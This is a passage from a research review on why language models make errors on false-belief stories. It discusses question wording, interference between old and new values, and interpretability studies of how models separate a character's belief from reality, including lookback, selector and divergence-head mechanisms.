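|---|---|---|
| The containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | 97% | 74% |
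| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The question about Mark came three years before the similar one about Marta. It also shows the largest difference between "thinks" and "will look", with the old place more likely after "thinks" in all four rows, as expected from the later studies. But the story about Mark adds that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away. Mark moved the cat before he left, so he knows where he put it, but a reader might take the added sentence as a hint that he is mistaken.

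Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a program answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we would suspect that it had memorised the answers without learning to multiply. This is a good argument against inferring a general ability from success on familiar stories, but it doesn't explain what went wrong in the altered ones.

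Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, using another of Ullman's alterations, in which a container has a misleading label but is transparent. In one story, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. As with outdated information, the wrong answer, "jam", would be right if Anna were mistaken, though here it does not describe an earlier state of the world. The researchers added one piece of information at a time and sampled 20 answers for each of 14 scenarios.

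| What the story says | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. The altered story requires this extra inference, so failing it does not show that a model handles ordinary false-belief stories by matching patterns. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) offers a related reason, that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. But telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside made no difference, though it should have helped if the problem was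 transparency itself.

The reply is only partly reassuring, because saying that Anna recognises the contents almost states what she believes. It supplies the step from perception to belief, much as Jeon and Lee's phrase "Liam does not know" does for an unseen event. Pi and colleagues accept that this step is arguably part of theory of mind, and that someone with a robust theory of mind should be able to make it unaided. They also note that people do relatively badly on this alteration, which makes it a doubtful test of a distinctively human ability.

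The need for an extra inference about seeing can't explain the errors about Mark and Marta, who moved the objects themselves. It remains a plausible explanation for the errors with transparent containers, which have continued since GPT-4. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested in 2026 mostly failed when someone moved an object in a see-through container.

### Stories with many moves

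When an object moves only once, a model has only one old location to confuse with the new one. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on more complicated stories. Characters move objects between containers and rooms, change them (by salting an apple, for instance), and tell each other what has happened. They may also watch in secret, or miss an event in the same room because they are distracted by a phone. The paper's program, ExploreToM, records every character's beliefs and works out the correct answers from them.

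The program also looks for stories that a particular model will get wrong. It builds each story a few events at a time, favouring partial stories *s* with a low value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

Here g(s) is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and h(s) estimates how unlikely the finished story is to meet the researchers' requirements, such as the number of characters. A low total therefore means that the story is difficult for the model and likely to meet the requirements.

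On stories in which objects moved between containers and rooms, GPT-4o answered 9% of questions about characters' beliefs correctly. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on a set of stories that had secret or distracted witnesses and objects moving between containers. Both models did much better on sets built around conversations. These figures are weak evidence of how often the models fail on ordinary stories, because the program selected the stories for their difficulty.

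Sclar, Yu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to unreliable *state tracking*, the ability to follow where things are and how they change. If an object moves three times, it has three old locations, and each is the right answer for a character who left while the object was there. A model must therefore ignore the latest location and also pick the right one among several outdated ones. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model that answered wrongly named the current location or the wrong old one.

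However, state tracking doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Training a small Llama model on ExploreToM's stories raised its ToMi score by 27 percentage points, but the stories had to require reasoning about beliefs, not just keeping track of objects.

### Interference between old and new values

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of interference between memories. In *proactive interference*, older information makes newer information harder to recall, while in *retroactive interference*, newer information makes older information harder to recall. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. If a nurse is asked for the latest reading and says "128", the cause may be proactive interference. If she is asked for the first reading and says "125", the cause may be retroactive interference.

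In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) measured proactive interference in language models. A model read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each update replaced a category's current word with a new one, and at the end the model had to give the latest word for every category. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400.

Accuracy fell by about the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled, and many models ended with accuracy near zero. Most mistakes were earlier words from the right category, although under heavy loads the models also produced words that had never appeared. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models. The tests ended in May 2025, so they don't include the current generation of models.

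A longer stream could also make the task harder simply because it contains more text. To check this, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories and scored below 5% with all 46, so length alone can't explain the failures. But this control changes how much the model has to retrieve and leaves the number of outdated words per category unchanged, so it doesn't isolate interference from old values either.

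Telling the models to forget all previous updates to a category improved accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates, and their errors then clustered around the words just before the instruction. When asked, models could correctly say that the answer was at the end of the stream, but this did not help them find it. Written reasoning did not generally help either. A fake exchange inserted late in the stream, in which a user asked for the current words and an assistant answered, did help. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it had done after 30 to 45 without the exchange. Wang and Sun think the exchange made the earlier updates look like part of a finished task.

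Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, greatly reduced the problem by training a component to give outdated entries less weight, but only in a tiny model with 793,000 parameters.

*Unable to Forget* tested only whether old words disrupt new ones. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used identical streams to measure interference in both directions, asking sometimes for the latest word in each category and sometimes for the first. With three words per category, the average model got about 94% right on either question. With 300, it recalled 25% of the first words and 3% of the latest ones.

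Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy at all lengths into one score for each type of question. All 39 models were better at recalling the first word than the latest. The average difference was large, at 1.73 times the standard deviation of the differences across models (*d* = 1.73). OpenAI's o1 had the top score for first words and one of the lowest for latest words, while Claude 4.5 Opus was almost equally good at both. Some of the individual scores look unreliable. For example, GPT-5 has the same score for first words as o1, although at the longest length it recalled only 38% of them and o1 recalled all of them. Errors of this kind are unlikely to have reversed the direction of the difference in all 39 models.

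In comparable experiments with people, new information usually disrupts old information more than the reverse. Chattaraj and Raj note that this result depends on the procedure, and they tested no people, so the contrast between people and models comes from different experiments. They suggest that early words gain an advantage in language models because every later position in the text can draw on them, but they did not examine any model's internal workings to test this.

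The two abilities also seem to be largely separate. A model's score on one type of question was a poor predictor of its score on the other. Model size accounted for about half of the variation in recall of first words but only 6% in recall of latest words, though the sizes of the commercial models are estimates.

### Applying interference to beliefs

These tasks contain no characters, so nobody misses an update, and the question specifies which word to report. The following is therefore an inference from the results, and neither Wang and Sun nor Chattaraj and Raj tested it.

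| Question | Correct location | Competing location | Type of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the object now? | The latest | An earlier one | Proactive |
| Where does someone who saw every move think it is? | The latest | An earlier one | Proactive |
| Where does someone who missed the last move think it is? | An earlier one | The latest | Retroactive |

If old values interfere with new ones more than new values interfere with old ones, models should do worse on true-belief questions than on false-belief questions. The gap should grow as the object moves more often. Larger models should improve more on false-belief questions than on true-belief questions. A model that gives an outdated location when asked where a character who saw the change thinks the object is should make that error just as often when asked where the object really is.

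Only some models' scores on existing tests fit the first prediction. On Jung and colleagues' plain ToMi stories, GPT-4o and Llama-3 did worse on true beliefs than on false ones, but the average across the eight models was higher for true beliefs. On the rewritten version of ToMi that de Haan and colleagues report, GPT-4o did better on true beliefs. A fixed advantage for earlier information can't explain both of GPT-4o's results.

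The results by model size come closer to what interference would predict. Among the models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, larger ones were more accurate on false beliefs. But they were less accurate on true beliefs, where interference would predict little change.

The small amount of interference in ToMi stories is also a problem for this explanation. Models in Chattaraj and Raj's experiment were seldom wrong when tracking 46 categories with three words each, so the single outdated location in a typical ToMi story should rarely cause an error. Yet Llama-3 got more than half of Jung and colleagues' true-belief questions wrong.

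The story about the wine provides the most direct evidence against the idea that memory of the garage simply crowded out the fridge. If it had, Olmo2 13b should have done badly both on where the object was and on where Marta thinks it is. Instead, it was good at completing statements about where the object was at the end of the story, but favoured the garage when the question used "Marta thinks". Replacing "thinks" with "goes to get" also made a large difference, even though it left the outdated location unchanged.

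In short stories, then, outdated-value errors are more likely to come from the wording of the question and the story's resemblance to familiar false-belief stories than from a general difficulty in recalling the latest value. Proactive interference may well matter in longer stories, such as those ExploreToM generates. Researchers could test this by having an object move two, ten or fifty times while one character watches throughout, then asking where the object is and where that character thinks it is. If accuracy fell on both questions as the number of moves grew, interference would be the better explanation, but if it fell only on the second, the difficulty would lie in the question about belief.

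## How a model separates belief from reality internally

When a model answers that Marta thinks the wine is in the garage, it may have tracked her knowledge incorrectly, or it may have had the right location available but output the other one. Three studies of open models have begun to distinguish these two errors in simpler stories, using activation patching and other changes to a model's internal state. They describe ways a model can select one stored value over another. None found a mechanism that suppresses the value a character did not perceive, although their measurements could have missed one.

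### Looking back for what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B, their main model, appears to reach "coffee" in four steps:

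1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for the coffee.
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the end of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the labels stored at "coffee" and bring back the label "second drink".
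4. Later heads use that label to find the second drink and bring back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 *lookbacks*. In each, the model has put one copy of a label next to some stored information and another at the point where it uses that information. An attention head can then match the two copies and retrieve the information.

Part of the evidence for step 4 comes from a second story, which mentioned Carla first and used new drinks, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the model's state at the end of this prompt into the original run. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the result depended on which layer they copied. From layer 56 onwards, the model answered "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was not in Carla's cup in either story. At those layers, the copied state evidently contained the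 label "first drink", and the model looked up the first drink in the original story.

In these stories neither character knows what the other has done. Other versions add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob should then believe the cup contains coffee, while Carla should have no belief about the bottle. The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief.

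To find out how the model uses these sentences, Prakash and colleagues took a story in which the character could not observe the other's actions and copied in states from a version in which the character could. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink, but only if they copied the right parts:

| Part of the prompt whose state they copied | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
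| The question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Copying either part alone did not work between layers 24 and 31. A lookback would produce this result, because a new label in one place would no longer match the old label in the other. Prakash and colleagues call this step the *visibility lookback*. They are less sure what it fetches, but their best guess is the label of the observed character, which would let the model look up Carla's coffee when answering about Bob.

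On this account, an event enters a character's belief when the model connects the character to the person who acted. If Carla cannot see Bob, the model doesn't make this connection, so it doesn't need to remove the beer from her belief. This looks quite different from inhibition, but the stories also don't require inhibition, because nobody changes anything that another character already had a belief about. Carla has no outdated belief about the bottle that could compete with the truth, and the instructions include an explicit rule that characters know nothing about what they cannot observe.

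Prakash and colleagues ran a preliminary check on BigToM, whose stories do contain outdated beliefs. Copying internal states between the true-belief and false-belief versions switched Llama-3-70B's answer to the other value, with a similar pattern across layers. However, the model carried this information in different parts of its internal state in the two sets of stories, so the shared mechanism is a similar procedure rather than one fixed component.

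Smaller models had more trouble with stories that included observation than with the basic ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% of questions correctly when the stories had no sentences about observation and 31% when they did. The larger Llama and Qwen models could still solve the basic version with three characters, three containers and three drinks, but none reliably solved the version with observation. The scores don't show what the wrong answers were, but they suggest that models can have difficulty connecting an event to its observers even if they can look up values well.

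### A value store and a selector

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts that state both a character's belief and the reality that conflicts with it: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completed one of three sentences. The correct completion is blue for "Anna thinks the cup is" and red for "In fact the cup is". The third sentence, "The cup is", mentions neither Anna nor reality.

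Steele and colleagues searched a model's internal state for a small part that controls its answer, and tested each candidate by exchanging it between two runs. For example, a model that has read that Anna believes the cup is blue normally answers "blue". If the researchers copy the right part from a run about a red cup into this run, the model answers "red", although nothing else has changed. This part stores the value, and they call it a *value slot*.

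A further test showed that Anna's belief and the real colour were not stored separately. A part of the model found using only belief questions also controlled answers about reality, with 89–95% of its original effect. The reverse was also true. The figures were a little lower for OLMo-2-7B, at 89% from belief to reality and 85% from reality to belief. The part that controls the colour therefore doesn't indicate whether it is the real colour or the one Anna believes.

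In one Qwen model, this information was still present where the colour appears. A *probe*, a small program trained to read information from a model's internal state, identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. However, the information was not in the part of that state that controlled the value.

Steele and colleagues found that a selector at the end of the question, which they call a *router*, controls whether the model answers with the believed value or the real one. To test it, they took the selector's state from a text about a belief involving a different object and colour, such as a green hat, and copied it into the end of "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red". The model answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. If the copied state had contained a colour, the answer would have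 been "green", so it must have carried an instruction to read out the believed value. This worked in every test case in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models. Copying the equivalent state from a text about reality turned answers about Anna's belief into answers about the real colour.

The selectors for belief and reality also seem to be separate, since using one in place of the other never achieved more than 28% of the normal effect. Steele and colleagues then removed each selector from ordinary runs, without copying in anything else, to check that the models relied on them.

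| Model | Correct about belief: normal | Correct about belief: selector removed | Correct about reality: normal | Correct about reality: selector removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 96% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 0% | 77% | 2% |

When the researchers removed the belief selector, the models' answers moved towards the real colour. Removing this selection signal produced a reality error even though both colours were still in the text and the value store was intact.

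This experiment tests only part of what a false-belief story requires, because the text says what Anna believes. In other items, the model had to infer the belief. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint, so Carol should think the cup is blue. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. Stated and inferred beliefs largely share a store. In the base models, which have had no instruction training, a part found with one kind of belief had 74–97% of its usual effect on the other.

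A small experiment with GPT-4o-mini comes closer to a standard false-belief test. The text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, then described someone painting the object a different colour. The model gave the new colour 91% of the time when the character saw this happen, and kept the original colour 84% of the time when the character did not. Unseen events probably still caused some errors, but Steele and colleagues could not examine this model's internal state.

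### The change between 3 and 7 billion parameters

In the story about Carol, three models with about 3 billion parameters either relied on the order of events or were unreliable, while three with 7 billion answered well regardless of the order. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% overall, but its score depended heavily on whether the painter Carol saw had acted last. Only the Qwen family appears at both sizes, so the other comparisons also involve different designs and training data.

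Part of the change seems to depend on how researchers prompt the model. After reading four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B could solve the story about Carol regardless of the order. But on the text about Anna's belief and the real colour, examples taught the model to rely on order and made its answers about belief worse.

In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied the same three small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B). They found a selector, a part that could switch the answer between reality and an alternative, such as a painting, a belief, a film or the past. A selector they found using one kind of alternative also worked for the others. It seems likely that small models have something that can select a value but do not reliably activate it themselves. This is an inference from two sets of tasks, since the companion paper did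 not use the story about Carol.

### Heads that detect an outdated record

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, used the task closest to the usual false-belief story. In one example, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model must say where Alice would go to find it. In the true-belief version, she watches him move it.

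An attention head might carry two kinds of information: whether Alice's belief is outdated and which street is the answer. To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed in one or both, then copied a single head's output from the model's run on one story into its run on the other.

| What differs | Story A | Story B | Answer the copied output should favour in story B |
|---|---|---|---|
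| Whether the belief is outdated | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Truck moves from Juniper to Elm and Alice sees it (answer: Elm) | Juniper |
| The answer | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Truck moves from Juniper to Elm and Alice misses it (answer: Juniper) | Elm |
| Both | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice sees it (answer: Juniper) | Elm |

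In the first row, the right answer to both stories is Elm Avenue. A head that carried only the street name would have no effect. A head that carried the information "this belief is outdated" would push the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in story B.

Sahin and colleagues measured each head's effect with a *causal mediation score*:

s = [f\*(c) − f\*(t)] − [f(c) − f(t)]

Here t is the correct answer to story B, and c is the answer that the copied output should favour. The model gives every possible next word a *logit*, a number that is higher for more likely words. f is the logit in the normal run, and f\* is the logit after copying. Suppose Elm has a logit of 20 and Juniper 14 in the normal run, and copying one head changes these to 18 and 16. The score is (16 − 18) − (14 − 20) = 4. Copying the head moved the model a long way towards Juniper, even though Elm still has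 the higher logit.

Only a small minority of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had a clear effect. The heads that responded to whether the belief was outdated, which Sahin and colleagues call *divergence heads*, were concentrated in layers 29 to 35. The heads that responded to a change of answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. These *retrieval heads* retrieve the name of the street. Only five heads belonged to both groups in the belief stories.

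The two effects are almost additive. For each head, the researchers added its score for changing whether the belief was outdated to its score for changing the answer. These sums correlated at r = 0.98 with the scores for changing both together, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the two sets of scores separately. In Gemma-2-27B, the other model tested, the sums correlated at 0.99. This suggests that detecting an outdated belief and retrieving the answer are largely separate processes.

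### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

The divergence heads are not specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues also used outdated photographs, as in the false-photograph task for children, and short Python programs. If a program copies a list and then changes the original, the copy keeps the old value. If it only gives the original list a second name, both names refer to the changed list. The copy is like Alice when she missed the move, and the second name is like Alice when she saw it.

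Largely the same heads responded in all three tasks. Their scores for a change in whether the record was outdated correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and programs. The researchers then took the average difference in the heads' output between outdated and current records in each task, and added it while the model answered questions about beliefs, a technique called *steering*. The difference from photographs moved the logits by 23.2 towards the other answer, slightly more than the 20.9 from beliefs, and the difference from programs moved them by 15.6. The transfer was weaker in other directions. For example, when the model answered questions about programs, the difference from beliefs had only 36% of the effect of the difference from programs.

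In the stories, the correct answer was the first location mentioned whenever Alice's belief was outdated, so a head could have been responding to position. To control for this, Sahin and colleagues used pairs of programs with the answer in the same position. Copying the divergence heads still changed the model's preference.

Another test narrows down what these heads detect. When a program changes one element of a list, an earlier copy of the list becomes outdated, but only in that element. The divergence heads' output reflected whether the question was about the copy much more than whether the element it asked about had changed. So the signal may mean something like "consult the stored record" rather than "these two answers conflict". In psychology, by contrast, inhibition is thought to be needed because two responses conflict.

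### Turning attention to the current location

To test whether the divergence signal affects where the retrieval heads attend, Sahin and colleagues steered the model just before 26 of those heads. On false-belief questions, the heads normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. After the researchers subtracted the signal for an outdated belief, the heads gave more attention to the current location than to the old one. Adding the signal on true-belief questions had the opposite effect.

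The answers changed much less than the attention did.

| | False-belief questions, signal subtracted | True-belief questions, signal added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without steering | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| Correct with steering | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| Correct after a random change of the same size | 94.7% | 85.8% |
| Named the other location after steering | 5.3% | 31.1% |

Subtracting the signal shifted the model's preference on false-belief questions by 13.5 logits on average, but the model still chose the old location almost every time, so that location must have been far ahead to begin with. It was easier to make the model attribute an outdated location to someone who knew the new one. In this model, at least, the outdated location was the stronger competitor, which fits the outdated-value errors of other models better than it fits a strong pull towards reality.

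Redirected attention also explained only part of the shift in preference. When the researchers kept the steering but restored what the retrieval heads had originally searched for, they undid 21% of the shift on false-belief questions and 58% on true-belief questions, so some of the signal must reach the answer by another route.

### Selection or suppression

A model that suppressed the unseen move would lower the score for "Juniper Lane", while a model that only selected would retrieve "Elm Avenue" and leave the score for "Juniper Lane" unchanged. The drop in attention to the current location can't distinguish these. A head's attention weights always add up to 100%, so more attention to one word leaves less for the others.

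The causal mediation score has the same limitation. It measures the difference between two logits, so it would be the same whether a head raised Elm's logit by four or lowered Juniper's by four. Prakash and colleagues and Steele and colleagues mainly report which answer the model gave, which doesn't separate the two possibilities either. All three studies show selection in the broad sense that a signal determines which value the model chooses, but they don't rule out that it does so partly by suppressing the other value.

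Language models can suppress words in other tasks. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) examined prompts that contain a false statement, which the model can either repeat or override with what it learned in training. When models gave the true answer, most of the effect came from a few attention heads that picked up the false word and lowered its score, rather than from heads that raised the score of the true one. Strengthening the attention weights of two or three of these heads substantially increased the number of true answers.

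It is less certain that this suppression targets falsehoods. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that the same heads may suppress copying in general, including the copying of true statements from the prompt. If so, they would be of little use for false-belief questions, because the old and current locations both appear in the story and the heads would make both less likely as answers.

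Some inhibition works by changing what a later head selects. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes "inhibition heads" that do this with names. In "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", they turn the later head's attention away from John, so it copies "Mary". Divergence heads could similarly turn the retrieval heads away from the current location, but they could equally well point them towards the old one. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that two locations are too few to show exactly how the signal directs retrieval.

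A third location would help, as it did in the research on children. Suppose the truck has been on Elm Avenue, then Oak Street, then Juniper Lane, and Alice saw it only on Oak Street. If the signal only turns attention away from Juniper Lane, the heads should attend to both other streets. If it points to where Alice last saw the truck, they should attend mainly to Oak Street. Reporting the logit for each street separately would also help, since a large drop for Juniper Lane would be evidence of suppression.

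### Heads that favour reality

The clearest sign of internal competition comes from an experiment designed and run by an AI system. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its study of small open models. In one example, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, but it is in New Jersey. The model has to say either where James thinks the final is or where it really is.

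In Pythia-1B, one head was especially important for questions about belief. Disabling it lowered accuracy on those questions from 86% to 34%. Three other heads supported answers about reality. Disabling them lowered accuracy on reality questions from 78% to 21% but raised it on belief questions to 100%. These three heads normally help the model give the true location, but they had evidently been interfering when the question was about what James believed.

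The perfect score is less impressive because the model now mostly repeated James's belief in answer to both kinds of question, and its average accuracy across them fell from 82% to about 60%.

A more selective intervention worked better. It used a probe to identify the kind of question, then strengthened the corresponding heads. For example, when the text said that someone falsely believed hydrogen had atomic number 3, the normal model answered a question about that belief with "1", the true number. Strengthening the belief head changed the answer to "3". Across all questions, this kind of intervention raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and 3.5 points in the largest. Strengthening the signal for the right answer was enough to correct these errors without disabling the heads that favoured reality.

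These results concern facts learned in training, so they may not apply to stories in which a character doesn't see an object being moved. Larger models have the same problem. In a multiple-choice test with the same kind of conflict, GPT-5.4 answered 49% of the belief questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 55%, while both answered almost all the reality questions correctly. The researchers could not check whether similar heads caused these errors.

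### Is reality the default?

Leslie and Polizzi propose that a child starts from the true location as the default. Steele and colleagues found something similar in models, which gave the real colour 75–100% of the time when the prompt was simply "The cup is". But that prompt mentions nobody's belief, so the real colour is a sensible answer. The result doesn't show that models also start by favouring the real colour when asked about Anna's belief.

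Their second-order questions are better evidence. Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right only 9% of the time, and base models typically gave the true colour. The instruction-trained version scored 94%. The base version reached 99% when a prompt took it through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, so it could avoid answering with the true colour while still having access to it, without any change to its parameters.

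Research with probes also shows signs of a default. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that a model's internal state contained information about both the main character's belief and an all-knowing observer's, with a bias towards the observer's. Steele and colleagues cite a study by Matteo Bortoletto and others in which the all-knowing view appeared in the earliest layers and the character's belief only in later ones. This order fits Leslie's account, but a probe can only show that information is present, not that the model was about to use it.

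Another result fits the idea of a default less well. When Steele and colleagues removed the reality selector from OLMo-2-7B, the model nearly always stopped giving the real colour. Removing the selector should have made little difference if a model gives the real answer whenever nothing selects another one. The default may instead depend on an active signal for reality. This result is not conclusive, because removing part of a model's state could also have side effects.

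In Qwen2.5-14B, subtracting the signal for an outdated belief rarely brought back the current location. Leslie's account would predict that it should, if that signal were what suppressed the current location. Pythia-1B learned to report other people's stated beliefs early in training and only later learned to give the true answer despite them. For a model trained to continue text, repeating a belief it has just read may be easier than giving an answer that contradicts it.

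A fairer test of Leslie's idea would track the scores for both locations across layers during a false-belief question. On his account, the current location should score higher than the old one in earlier layers and lower in later ones. If the model selects the old location directly, the current one should never score clearly higher.

### What an inhibition failure would look like inside a model

The three studies describe different parts of the task. Prakash and colleagues explain how an observed event becomes part of a character's belief. Steele and colleagues explain how a question about belief leads to a different value from a question about reality. Sahin and colleagues explain how a model retrieves an old value when a record is outdated. Nobody has shown that these parts belong to one mechanism in one model. If they do, a reality error in the radish story could arise in several ways.

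| What goes wrong | Effect in the radish story | Is it an inhibition failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The model connects an event to someone who did not perceive it | It treats Liam as having seen Owen move the radish | No, it has misjudged what Liam knows |
| The selector for belief is weak | It answers as if the question were where the radish is | Only in the behavioural sense |
| The signal for an outdated belief is weak | Retrieval heads bring back "bottle" instead of "crate" | Only in the behavioural sense |
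| The signals are normal, but the score for "bottle" stays too high | "Bottle" wins although the model has also retrieved "crate" | Yes, in a sense close to the psychological one |

This table is inferred from how models succeed. Prakash and colleagues used only stories whose questions the model answered correctly, and Sahin and colleagues' model answered 97% of its false-belief questions correctly. All three studies used short stories with a fixed structure, and Sahin and colleagues have not tested the attention heads they identified on the more varied stories from ExploreToM.

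A weak or missing selection signal seems the most likely cause of many errors, because removing a selector caused errors in Steele and colleagues' experiment and strengthening a belief head corrected some in Pythia. A model can also have the right value available when it gives the wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), which studied a different task, models had to report one of several competing variables. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe could still read the correct value from its final layer 74% of the time.

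Weak selection could also explain some outdated-value errors. Steele and colleagues always gave Anna a belief that differed from reality, so their selector could be picking either the value Anna believes or the value that is not real. If it picks the value that is not real, the word "thinks" might activate it even when a character knows the truth, which would fit the verb's effect on OLMo 2 models. Researchers could test this by adding a third value that matches neither Anna's belief nor reality, and by including questions about people whose beliefs are correct.

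Llama-3-70B, the main model Prakash and colleagues studied, would be a good model for investigating the cause of reality errors, because it did so badly on false-belief questions when Jung and colleagues gave it a list of who perceived each event. Researchers could take two stories in this format, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong, and copy the selection signal from the first into the second. If this corrected the answer, the signal in the second story had been too weak. If the signal was as strong in the second story as in the first, the model would have selected the old location but failed to give it as the answer, and suppression would be the more likely explanation.
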